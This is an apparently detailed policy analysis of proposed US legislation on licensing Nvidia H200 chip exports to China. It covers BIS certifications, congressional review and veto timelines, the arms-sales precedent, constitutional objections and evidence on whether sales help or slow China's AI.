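Before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could license the sale of an H200 or another covered chip to a buyer from a country of concern, it would have to certify to Congress that the sale met several conditions. The December text requires three certifications, which cover the buyer's conduct, the American chip supply and the American lead in computing power. The Senate bill and the June amendment reword these and add a fourth, on national security. Read literally, the certifications would rule out a sale to almost any large Chinese technology company.

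Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 50,000 H200s to Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, for a data center in Shanghai. Tencent plans to use some of the chips itself and rent out the rest.

### What Congress would receive

At least 30 days before approving the license, BIS would have to send a package of documents to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. Under the Senate bill and the June amendment, it would contain:

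- the license application and the proposed license;
- the number of chips, with their control-list number and technical parameters;
- the "ultimate consignee" (the company that receives the chips) or the end user;
- all the license conditions;
- the certifications and the analyses behind them;
- a technical assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, AI cloud services and covered chips, including global market share.

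The technical assessment has to treat models, cloud services and chips separately, and the Tencent sale would probably affect them differently. It would raise Nvidia's share of the chip market but also help Tencent compete with American AI models and cloud services. An unfavorable assessment would not by itself stop the sale, because Commerce has to reach a particular conclusion only in the certifications.

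The package must include an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence "if applicable". The bill doesn't define that term, and the Director has no duty to write an assessment. If the intelligence agencies disagreed with Commerce about Tencent, the assessment would be their most direct way to tell Congress.

### Support for the military and security services

BIS would have to certify that the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly.

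This certification covers everything the buyer does, not just how it uses the chips. If Tencent used all 50,000 H200s only for video games but ran a police database on older servers, it would still be supporting surveillance. The words "has not" also cover past conduct, which a license condition can't change.

The two later texts make the certification harder by adding that the US government must have "no information indicating" such support. Any such information, from any agency, would be enough to prevent certification. The Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, so the government has already published information that suggests such support. Tencent has called the listing a mistake. An official could also argue that the listing doesn't prove Tencent has helped the armed forces, because the list also includes companies for their links to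 government programs, but the clause doesn't require proof.

Removing Tencent from the list would make the certification look less absurd, but the government would still have the evidence behind the listing. The clause also favors obscure buyers, because the government may have no information about a company founded last month.

China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the government moves technology and expertise between civilian companies and the military, is a further obstacle. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. For a country with such a policy or law, BIS would have to explain how the license conditions address the "specific threats" that the policy or law creates.

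BIS could require Tencent to screen its cloud customers, keep records and admit auditors, but these conditions would not override Chinese law. If a Chinese security agency demanded access to the chips, Tencent would probably have to comply, and it might not be allowed to tell Nvidia.

An official who read the certification honestly could not sign it for Tencent, and could not easily sign it for any other big Chinese internet company, since they all operate under the same laws. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast seems to have intended this result, as he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" when his committee approved the bill.

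An American carmaker that wanted 200 H200s for its own data center in Shanghai would have a better chance of approval, because BIS could check its records in the United States and punish the parent company for a violation. But the same Chinese laws would apply to its Shanghai subsidiary, so Commerce would still have to make some optimistic assumptions to certify the sale.

### American supply

The supply certification became easier to make after the December text. The December text requires BIS to certify that the sale won't reduce the availability of covered chips for US persons, and that there is enough of every major component to meet "the entirety" of US persons' demand. It names high-bandwidth memory as an example, so BIS could not certify a sale of any size during a memory shortage.

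The later texts drop the requirement to meet all American demand. BIS would instead certify that the license will not harm the US defense industrial base, "including" the availability of covered chips and their major components for US persons. The size of the sale therefore matters. Each H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so Tencent's order would use 300,000 stacks, enough for 37,500 B200s at eight stacks each.

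The sale could deprive American buyers of those B200s if Nvidia built new H200s to fill Tencent's order, because they would compete for memory with chips for American customers. If the H200s came from the stockpile in Hong Kong, their memory would already be installed and couldn't be used in a B200. BIS would then only have to consider whether American companies wanted those H200s.

FDD Action argues that American companies should not have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern. An official could sign the later version of the certification for a sale to Tencent without violating that principle if American buyers had enough chips or preferred newer ones. The new reference to the defense industrial base might make signing even easier, because BIS could argue that a shortage counts only if it affects companies that supply the military. However, the word "including" suggests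 that any shortage for US persons counts.

### The lead in computing power

BIS would also have to certify that the license will not harm the American advantage over the buyer's country in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". The later texts add "technology leadership" to this certification.

If this certification is read literally, no official could sign it for any sale to a data center in China. The order would raise China's total processing performance (TPP) by about 792 million, as much as 22,000 B200s would. Khawam's figures imply that Chinese factories were expected to make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026, so the order would equal about 11 percent of that year's expected production.

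The bill doesn't specify whether the advantage is a difference or a ratio, but the sale would reduce both. As an illustration, suppose the United States has the equivalent of 5 million H200s and China has 1 million:

| | US | China | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the sale | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 5.00 |
| After the sale | 5,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 3,950,000 | 4.76 |
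| After the sale, if US buyers also add 100,000 | 5,100,000 | 1,050,000 | 4,050,000 | 4.86 |

The last row follows the H200 rule's 50 percent cap. The difference grows but the ratio falls, so an official who counted those American purchases could claim that the absolute lead had grown. That argument would be weak, because American companies would have bought their chips whether or not BIS licensed the sale to Tencent.

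BIS could make a better argument for signing, which is that "adversely impact" means a significant effect and 50,000 chips are too few to have one. But BIS would consider each license separately, and the certifications don't limit the total. Eighteen sales of this size would come to 900,000 chips, twice the expected Chinese production for 2026.

The word "nationally" also creates a gap. If Tencent put the chips in Malaysia instead of Shanghai, they would not add to the computing power installed in China, even though a Chinese company owned them. BIS could then easily make this certification, though it would still need to make the one about Tencent's conduct.

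### National security

The later texts also require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to certify that the license "will not adversely impact the national security of the United States". This may be the easiest condition for the Trump administration to certify, because it includes no test that an outsider could apply and the administration has already argued that controlled H200 sales are good for national security. In the H200 rule, BIS called its easier policy "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

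An official who believed that could sign the certification for a sale to Tencent in good faith. The certification has no provision for weighing commercial benefits against military risks, so an official who thought the chips would help China's military could not sign it.

### Can anyone verify how the chips are used?

The certification about the buyer depends on "verifiable and enforceable" mechanisms, which critics of the H200 rule say do not exist. Egan and Sanders doubt that BIS can verify even the promises it already collects. McGuire, quoted by Khawam, argues that no policy on exporting AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He expects China's military will be able to use the chips despite the rule's safeguards.

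If McGuire is right, BIS could not truthfully make this certification for any Chinese company. The evidence Khawam cites supports the weaker claim that verification would be very difficult and that the most likely buyers are hard to trust. He gives no estimate of how often Chinese buyers have diverted chips they bought under a license.

The chips' location is one of the easier parts of a sale to check. US inspectors could visit Tencent's data center and count the H200s, but they would need China's commerce ministry to cooperate. Tracking software could show whether chips had moved between visits. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some foreign cloud companies would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which could support US government audits, according to Faisal.

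Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. A Tencent customer could say it was forecasting the weather when it was designing weapons, and an inspector looking at the server would see no difference. The H200 rule restricts who may receive models trained on the chips, but a trained model is a set of files that someone could copy to a military network without moving any chips.

Enforcement has limits too. If BIS discovered a violation, it could blacklist Tencent and cut off future sales, but the 50,000 H200s would stay in Shanghai and keep working. The threat of losing future sales might still strongly deter a company that needed more American chips.

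The administration responds that its conditions are strict. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms, Khawam reports. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's announcement of the rule that export controls should change with technology while protecting national security. In the rule, BIS promises that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the exporters' certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

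Lutnick's answer doesn't resolve the objection, because strict terms may not be verifiable. A stronger defense of licensing is that it gives BIS at least some information, including a list of the Chinese companies that intend to rent the chips, which BIS doesn't get when a smuggler sells them.

### How do these differ from the exporter's certifications?

The bill's certifications cover much the same subjects as the H200 rule's, but most of the bill's standards are much stricter. The table compares the exporter's certifications with those in the Senate bill and the June amendment.

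| Subject | The exporter, under the H200 rule | BIS, under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military ties | The chips are not for military use, and no military user will get remote access to them | The buyer does not support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities in any way, and never has |
| Supply | No delays to the exporter's own US orders, and no diversion of factory capacity needed for US users | No harm to the availability of chips or major components for any US person |
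| Computing power | Exports of the product stay within 50 percent of its US sales | No harm to the US lead in installed computing power |
| National security | No separate certification | No harm |

Tencent could therefore be an approved buyer under the H200 rule and still fail under the bill. The rule requires the exporter to address only these particular chips and users who meet BIS's definitions or are on certain blacklists, while the bill would require BIS to make a certification about the whole company.

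The bill's supply standard is broader than the H200 rule's. Under the rule, Nvidia certifies that its own American customers will not wait longer. If Nvidia bought so much memory that AMD ran short, that would not count as a delay to Nvidia's orders, but it could count under the bill. The bill would also cover chips for an American company's data centers abroad, since the company is still a US person there. The rule covers only chips for use in the United States.

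BIS wrote that it intended the rule's conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, while the bill would not allow the American lead in computing power to shrink at all.

The bill would leave the exporter's certifications in place, and BIS would probably base much of its own analysis on them. That could be a problem, because Nvidia gets its information about Tencent's customers from Tencent. If Nvidia knowingly gave BIS a false certification, its executives could face criminal charges and up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The bill has no penalty for an official who certifies something false to Congress.

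### Would the certifications amount to a ban?

If applied as written, the later texts would ban H200 sales to large Chinese companies. Commerce could not certify a sale to Tencent because of the company's past conduct and the government's own information about it. Any buyer with a data center in China would also fail the computing power requirement.

Officials probably would not read the certifications as requiring BIS to refuse every Chinese buyer. The bill sets up a detailed procedure for reviewing sales and requires BIS to explain how license conditions address military-civil fusion. Neither would make much sense if Congress wanted that result. The drafters also knew how to write a ban, since they wrote one for restricted chips. BIS could therefore argue that the certifications must allow some sales.

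The 1998 law that moved satellites to the State Department's control offers a precedent. Before any export of missile technology to China, it requires the president to certify that the export will not "measurably improve" China's missile or space launch capabilities. Administrations have signed such certifications many times, often for industrial equipment with civilian uses. The word "measurably" gives them some discretion, and Mast's bill has no such word.

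How much the certifications restrained an administration would therefore depend on how seriously it took them. An administration that opposed the sales could cite them to refuse every application. If it wanted the sales, it could sign, but its officials would have to send their written reasoning to two committees. To approve a sale to Tencent, they would have to claim that the government had no information of a kind that the Defense Department has published. Some officials might refuse, which could stop a sale even if the White House supported it.

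As written, the computing-power certification is so strict that an administration could approve a chip sale only by ignoring its plain meaning. Having done that once, it could do the same for a sale of any size. If Congress wants case-by-case review to be meaningful, it should change the certification to a test of significant harm and require BIS to count earlier sales.

### Who could challenge a weak certification?

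BIS would have to prepare the package "in coordination with" the other agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, including the Defense Department. The bill itself would not give the Defense Department a veto, because coordination does not require its consent. But the department could object that a certification for Tencent contradicted its own list, and its officials could repeat that objection if a congressional committee called them to testify.

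The two committees would be best placed to find mistakes, because they would have the underlying analyses. They could hold hearings, ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, or try to block the sale. If BIS left out a certification, they could argue that the 30-day waiting period had not begun. None of the texts lets them reject a certification just because it is unconvincing.

Outsiders would have little chance to challenge the certifications. ECRA generally keeps license applications confidential, so journalists and Nvidia's competitors might never see the package. ECRA's limits on court review of BIS decisions would probably apply to the certifications too, because the bill would add its new section to the same part of that law.

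The bill also doesn't require BIS to correct a certification later. If an intelligence agency learned a month after the sale that Tencent was renting H200s to the military, BIS could revoke the license under its existing powers, but the bill would not require it to do so or to tell Congress.

### What the Senate defense-bill text changes

The Senate defense-bill text appears to replace most of these certifications with ones that are easier to sign. According to Senator Jim Banks, Commerce would have to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips will not:

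- undermine the US supply or divert global foundry capacity, meaning the capacity of factories that make chips for other companies;
- violate existing controls on end users and end uses;
- facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties.

His summary does not mention the buyer's past conduct, the government's information about it, the American lead in computing power or a general national security test. The remaining certifications closely resemble those in the H200 rule, except that Commerce, rather than the exporter, would make them.

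BIS could probably make all of these certifications for a sale to Tencent. The government has already approved the company as an H200 buyer, which implies that BIS does not think such a sale would violate its existing controls. Tencent could promise to screen its cloud customers, and BIS could accept that promise, as it does now. The supply certification would be the main obstacle, at least if Nvidia had to make new chips for the order.

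The change would also weaken Congress's position in a dispute. Under the June amendment, a member could cite the Defense Department's list and ask how BIS had certified that the government had no such information, but the version Banks describes would let BIS reply that the list is not one of its end-user controls. If the final defense bill follows his version, the certifications would make Commerce answerable for conditions that already exist, but would no longer come close to banning H200 sales to China.

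## How could Congress block a sale?

To stop the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from licensing an H200 sale to China, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which becomes law with a majority in both houses and the president's signature. A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Khawam writes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions under the arms-sales law that Mast used as his model, and that none has stopped a sale.

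The review would still delay every sale by at least 30 days and give two committees detailed information about it. In arms sales, the threat of a public fight has mattered more than the resolutions, but the same is doubtful for chips.

### From notice to veto

Take again the sale of 50,000 H200s to Tencent. Under the December text and the June amendment, the process would have five steps:

1. BIS sends its package of documents to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees.
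2. The committees' receipt of the certifications starts a 30-day clock. BIS cannot issue the license before it runs out.
3. A member who objects introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale, and both houses pass it in identical form.
4. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. If he does neither while Congress is in session, it becomes law.
5. After a veto, each house votes on an override. If every member votes, it takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

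Congress never has to approve the sale. If it does nothing for 30 days, BIS can issue the license.

### Counting the days

Both texts require Congress to have "enacted" the resolution before the 30th day, so passing it in time is not enough. A president who uses all ten days takes 11 or 12 calendar days, because of the Sundays. If BIS sent its notice on a Monday, the latest possible dates would be:

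| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (Monday) | The committees receive the certifications. |
| 16 (Wednesday) | Congress sends the resolution to the president. |
| 28 (Monday) | The president vetoes it. |
| 29 (Tuesday) | Both houses override the veto. |
| 30 (Wednesday) | If they have not, BIS can issue the license. |

Congress would therefore have 16 days to read the package, draft a resolution and pass it in both houses. It would then have about one day for two override votes. Any recess during the month would make this harder.

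The Senate can delay even a one-page resolution in the same way it delayed the defense bill in the summer of 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the majority leader moved to take up the bill on 24 June. The Senate did not vote on limiting debate on that motion until 14 July, 20 days later, and the vote failed even though senators favored it by 50 to 46.

Congress can pass a law revoking a license at any time, even after the 30 days. This matters for arms sales because a fighter jet can take years to build and deliver, but chips can arrive much sooner. If Tencent's H200s came from the stockpile in Hong Kong, they could be in a mainland data center within days of the license, and no American law could bring them back. Congress would have more time if Nvidia still had to make the chips.

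### Could the two committees veto a sale?

No version of the bill is known to let the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees block a license on their own, although some press reports in January 2026 gave the impression that they could. Even if both committees voted unanimously against the Tencent sale, BIS could issue the license on day 30.

A committee veto would also be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision of an immigration law that let either house of Congress overturn a decision to suspend a person's deportation. The House had used it against Jagdish Chadha, a student whom an immigration judge had allowed to stay. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The same requirement rules out a veto by a committee, which is only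 part of one house.

The committees might have more power to protect a sale than to stop one, because a resolution to block a sale would normally go to them first, and a chair who supported the sale could decline to take it up.

Some of the bill's opponents made the opposite mistake. Khawam reports posts claiming that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Only BIS, not any member of Congress, could approve a sale. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) more accurately describes the bill as a process for Congress to "oversee" chip exports.

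### How the versions differ

| Version | Wait | Wait in summer | Blocking resolution | Fast track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December text | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| January substitute, as Khawam describes it | 30 days | 60 days | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Senate bill | 30 days | 60 days | No clause | No |
| June amendment | 30 days | 60 days | Yes, with limits on its contents | No |
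| Senate defense-bill text, as Senator Jim Banks describes it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The fast track in the December text comes from a 1976 law on arms sales. In the Senate, if the Banking Committee did not act on a resolution to block a sale within ten days, any senator could ask the full Senate to take the resolution away from the committee. The rules also limit debate, so opponents could not filibuster, and a simple majority could pass the resolution.

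The fast track is weaker in the House. The December text makes a motion to take up the resolution "highly privileged", which means it can go ahead of most other business, but only after the committee has reported the resolution. The House's usual way around an unwilling committee is a petition signed by 218 members, which can be used only after the measure has been in committee for 30 legislative days. Legislative days are roughly the days on which the House meets, so BIS could issue the license long before then. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee could therefore stop a resolution even with the fast track.

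The timing would be tight in the Senate too. If a senator introduced a resolution the day after BIS's notice and the Banking Committee ignored it, the full Senate could not take it up until day 11. If the president planned to use his full ten days, both houses would then have five days to pass the resolution and send it to him.

The June amendment keeps the joint resolution but drops the fast track, so senators could filibuster the resolution, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. This hardly matters if the president is going to veto the resolution, because the override needs 67. The bigger change is that a single senator could no longer force a vote. Senator Bernie Sanders used the fast track in November 2024 to make the Senate vote on arms sales to Israel. He lost by wide margins, but every senator present had to take a public position. Under the June amendment, Senate leaders could protect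 the president from such a vote by not scheduling one.

Without a fast track, the resolution clause adds very little, because Congress can already block a sale by passing a law. The Senate bill has the 30-day wait but no resolution clause, so FDD Action's summary of it mentions certifications and notification but no power to block. Congress would still have almost the same power to block the Tencent sale under that bill.

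### What could a resolution disclose?

The June amendment allows a resolution to contain only these details from the license application:

- the number of chips;
- their control-list number and technical parameters;
- the company that receives the chips, or the end user.

A resolution could identify the sale as 50,000 chips, each with a total processing performance of 15,832, going to Tencent. It could not include the price or license conditions, and it probably could not name Nvidia, though anyone could identify the company from the technical parameters.

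The limit probably exists because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) keeps license applications confidential, while a joint resolution is public. Without the limit, members might not know which details they could publish.

The government publishes notices of major arms sales, so journalists and advocacy groups can oppose a sale during the review. Khawam considers this publicity one of the main benefits of notifying Congress. But none of the three published texts requires BIS to publish its notices. Under ECRA, a committee can disclose confidential licensing information only if the full committee decides that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. If nobody introduced a resolution, the public might never learn that the review had happened. Requiring BIS to publish the three details that a resolution may already contain would make each review public.

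### What will the defense bill contain?

Senator Jim Banks' July summary of the Senate defense-bill text does not mention a waiting period or a resolution. On 4 December 2026, Faisal reported that the measure would give Congress "a 30-day window to block licences" for chips below the Blackwell class. Negotiators may have taken the 30-day window from the House version, or Banks' summary may have omitted it.

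A "window to block" could still mean either a fast track or just a 30-day wait. The final defense bill will have a fast track like the one in the December text only if it sets special rules for debating a resolution, for example by citing section 601(b) of the 1976 law. If it sets only a waiting period, Congress would have to use its ordinary procedures to block a sale.

### The 60-day summer rule

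Congress usually leaves Washington for most of August, so a 30-day review in summer could end before members returned. The Senate bill and the June amendment therefore extend the review to 60 days if BIS submits its notice between 10 July and 7 September.

However, the June amendment has a drafting gap. Its summer rule changes "30 days" to "60 days" only in the paragraph on notice. The paragraph on blocking a sale still refers to a resolution enacted within 30 days. If BIS gave notice of the Tencent sale on 15 July 2027, it could not approve the license until 13 September, but the blocking clause would cover only a resolution enacted before 14 August. Congress would probably be away for the last two weeks before that August deadline.

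A resolution enacted on 10 September could still stop the sale if it expressly prohibited the license, because a newer law prevails over an older one. The gap would matter more if negotiators restored the fast track, because opponents could argue that the fast track no longer applied after the first 30 days. Applying the 60-day period to both paragraphs would fix this. The Senate bill also leaves "30 days" in its second paragraph, but since that bill has no blocking clause, BIS would just have to wait the longer period.

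The rule also gives BIS a reason to delay some notices. If BIS gave notice on 7 September, it would have to wait until 6 November to issue the license, but if it gave notice a day later, it could issue the license on 8 October. For any notice ready between 10 August and 7 September, BIS could therefore issue the license sooner by waiting until 8 September to send the notice. Congress might then receive several notices on the same day, just after members returned.

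No version is known to extend the review over Christmas and New Year, when Congress is also away. A sale notified just before those weeks would be especially hard to block at the end of a two-year Congress, when all unfinished measures expire. If BIS gave notice on 11 December 2028, the 30 days would end on 10 January 2029. A resolution introduced in December but not passed would expire when the new Congress met on 3 January, and members would have to start again with a week left. If Congress passed the resolution in December and then adjourned for good, the president could block it by leaving it unsigned for ten days, a "pocket veto" that Congress cannot override.

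### The arms-sales model

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the executive branch to notify Congress before it approves a major arms sale. The notice period is 30 days for most countries and 15 for NATO members and some other allies.

Mast's bill is stricter than section 36 in two ways. Section 36 covers only sales above certain dollar amounts, which start in the tens of millions for most countries, while the bill has no minimum. An American carmaker buying 200 H200s for use in Shanghai would have to wait as long as Tencent. The bill also lacks section 36's emergency waiver, so BIS could not shorten the 30-day wait.

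Congress once had a much stronger veto over arms sales. Until the 1980s, it could block one with a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and which doesn't go to the president. In October 1981, the House voted 301 to 111 to stop President Reagan from selling AWACS radar planes to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48. If three senators had changed their votes, Congress would have blocked the sale. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that this kind of veto was unconstitutional, and in 1986 Congress replaced it with the joint resolution.

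Later that year, Congress came the closest it ever has to blocking a sale under the new procedure. Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia, and Congress passed a resolution against it by 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House. Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override fell one vote short. That vote came about two months after the formal notice, so even a successful override would have missed the bill's 30-day deadline.

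A big majority for a resolution can shrink once a president asks his own party for support, and he needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto. Neither party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so any override needs votes from the president's party. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate fell far short of overriding him.

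Still, Congress has more influence than the number of successful resolutions suggests. The Saudis did not get the Stingers in the 1986 sale, and administrations have delayed or changed other sales before a resolution could come to a vote.

### Why informal holds matter more

Most of this influence comes from a practice that isn't in the statute. Since 1976, the State Department has told the committees confidentially about planned arms sales before giving formal notice. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, writes that this early review typically lasts 20 to 40 days. Committee staff can request classified briefings, look into the buyer and raise concerns.

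The chair or ranking member of a committee that oversees arms sales can also place a "hold" on a sale. According to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam quotes, the department then "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer" until the concern is resolved. One lawmaker can therefore delay a sale even when Congress lacks the two-thirds majority to stop it by law. The administration honors holds partly because ignoring them might lead Congress to pass stricter laws.

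Holds have no legal force, however. In February 2025, the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee could respond only by seeking a joint resolution.

If a similar practice developed for chips, the four lawmakers who could place holds in late 2026 would be Mast and Gregory Meeks in the House, and Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren in the Senate. Mast wrote the bill, Meeks voted for it in committee, and Warren co-leads the Senate bill. At least one of them would almost certainly object to selling Tencent 50,000 H200s.

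For that reason, the Trump administration would have little incentive to adopt the practice. In arms sales, the committees usually agree that the United States should arm the buyer and object only to particular weapons or timing. With chips, some of the lawmakers who could place holds would oppose nearly every sale to a large Chinese company. If BIS respected their holds, it would give up the sales that the H200 rule was meant to allow. It would lose far fewer by giving formal notice, waiting 30 days and relying on a veto.

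An informal practice of early consultation might develop under a later president, or for less controversial buyers such as the American carmaker. BIS could use it to separate those sales from ones likely to be contentious. Congress can also pressure the Commerce Department by other means, including hearings, budget cuts and, in the Senate, delays to its nominees.

Writing holds into the bill would not help, because a binding hold would be a committee veto. Khawam adds that the informal system works because it is voluntary and confidential. Congress could legally require BIS to brief the committees a month before giving formal notice. That would give members time to understand a sale before the 30-day period began, without letting any one of them block it.

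### Does the bill invade the president's powers?

Opponents argue that the bill interferes with the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam reports that David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. Opponents can also point out that the president negotiates with China and may need to offer or withhold chips as part of a deal. They can cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations.

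But the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". The president controls chip exports because Congress delegated part of that power to the executive branch. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, most recently ECRA. Congress can limit or take back the power it has delegated. *Curtiss-Wright* also fits this view, since the company in that case had broken an arms embargo that the president imposed under a resolution of Congress.

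*INS v. Chadha* limits how Congress can intervene in individual sales. The court objected to vetoes that skipped passage by both houses or presentation to the president. The bill respects that limit because it uses a joint resolution, which goes through both steps like an ordinary law.

Khawam also notes that no court has struck down the arms-sales procedure in 50 years. But no resolution has ever taken effect, so nobody has had a blocked sale to sue over, which weakens this evidence. The 1998 satellite law is better evidence. It moved satellites to the State Department's control, which also brought large satellite exports under section 36, and Congress and the president operated under the law for more than a decade.

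The constitutional objection looks weak, especially for chips like the H200. The president could still negotiate and veto any resolution, and the bill would mainly require him to wait and to explain the sale. The ban on the most powerful chips would restrict him more, but Congress has banned exports before, including weapons for state sponsors of terrorism.

The objection could still matter outside court. Presidents sometimes sign a bill but say they will treat parts of it as advisory, as Trump did with several defense bills in his first term. If he did the same here and BIS then licensed the Tencent sale without notice, it is unclear who could sue. ECRA limits court review of BIS decisions, and members of Congress rarely have standing in such cases. Nvidia might still hesitate to ship under such a license, because a later administration could argue that it was never valid.

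## Would withholding the chips slow China's AI or help its chipmakers?

Both sides want American AI to stay ahead of China's, but they disagree about how chip sales affect that lead. Supporters of sales argue that the chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Opponents argue that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most, and that Chinese factories can't make up the shortage.

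The evidence from 2026 favors opponents of the sales, at least for the next few years. China makes too few advanced chips to replace American ones, and its government protects Huawei whether or not Washington allows sales. But Beijing is also blocking most of the H200s that Washington has approved, so a US ban would probably matter more for newer chips than for the H200.

### The case for selling

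David Sacks argues that strict export controls have backfired. As Khawam summarizes the argument, the controls let the Chinese chip companies Huawei and Cambricon gain market share while American companies lost revenue.

Huawei can use the money from each chip it sells to improve the next one. Each sale also gives engineers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips, and moving that software back to Nvidia's would take time and money. Huawei could then offer the same chips and software to customers in other countries. If Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips instead, Washington can threaten to cut off the supply later.

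Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar case on an earnings call in 2025. He complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), and added that "shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". Supporters of sales also argue that the revenue helps pay for American research.

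The threat of cutting off chips gives Washington leverage only if Chinese buyers believe it, and buyers who believe it have good reason to find another supplier. The H20 ban of April 2025 lasted only about three months, but it showed Chinese companies that Washington could stop their supply at any time.

### The case for withholding

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. Chris McGuire goes furthest, proposing to ban all AI chip sales to China.

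David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, set out the argument in more detail in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He said that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend. It has far less computing power, which AI companies need to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so a shortage slows research as well as sales.

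Feith also disputes that America wins when its chipmakers hold a large share of the Chinese market. Chips are only one part of the AI business, along with models, cloud services and applications. Alibaba could use chips bought from Nvidia to compete with American cloud companies in other countries. Nvidia's gain could then be smaller than the loss to the rest of the American AI industry, although Feith gives no estimate of either.

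### How many chips are at stake?

The best records come from Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee, which published license data on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

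EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped". The 3.4 million figure probably overstates demand, because a buyer that expects BIS to approve only some of the chips it requests loses little by asking for too many.

Estimates of Chinese production are less certain. Khawam's figures imply about 450,000 H200-equivalents for 2026. Feith cites the Institute for Progress (IFP), which put Huawei's output for the year at 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents" and American production at about 6.89 million. The B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, 3.4 times that of the H200. On that basis, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 210,000 to 550,000 H200s, a range that includes Khawam's figure.

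The table puts these quantities in H200-equivalents. It treats every chip in the license records as an H200, though some are AMD's faster MI325X.

| Quantity | H200-equivalents | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that companies asked to sell to China | 3.4 million | License records |
| Chips that BIS approved for China | About 880,000 | License records |
| Most that the H200 rule would allow | Nearly 900,000 | Estimate from early 2026 |
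| Output of Chinese factories in 2026 | About 450,000 | Forecast |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 210,000 to 550,000 | Forecast |
| American production in 2026 | About 23.5 million | Forecast |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Estimate |

Only the first two rows come from official records, and neither shows how many chips are running in Chinese data centers. The production figures date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they are forecasts of factory output. The conversion from B300s is rough because the B300's high TPP comes from its speed at 4 bits, which is less useful for training.

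Even so, the differences are large enough to show that the approved chips, if they all arrived, would add far more computing power than Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. Together with Huawei's output, they would give China 1.1 million to 1.4 million H200-equivalents, at least two and a half times what Huawei could supply alone.

But the sales would not bring China close to the United States. American production would still be 16 to 22 times as large as this combined supply, compared with at least 43 times Huawei's output alone. Some American chips go to customers in other countries, so the gap in installed computing power between the two countries would be smaller.

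Which comparison matters more depends on what the United States is trying to prevent. If it wants to keep a huge lead in total computing power, it could do so while selling China 880,000 H200s. If it wants to stop any Chinese company from training a model as good as the best American ones, that lead offers less protection, because one company needs only a small part of a country's computing power. Khawam writes that the chips allowed under the H200 rule would be enough to train models that match or exceed the best American models as of March 2026.

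### What do Chinese developers say?

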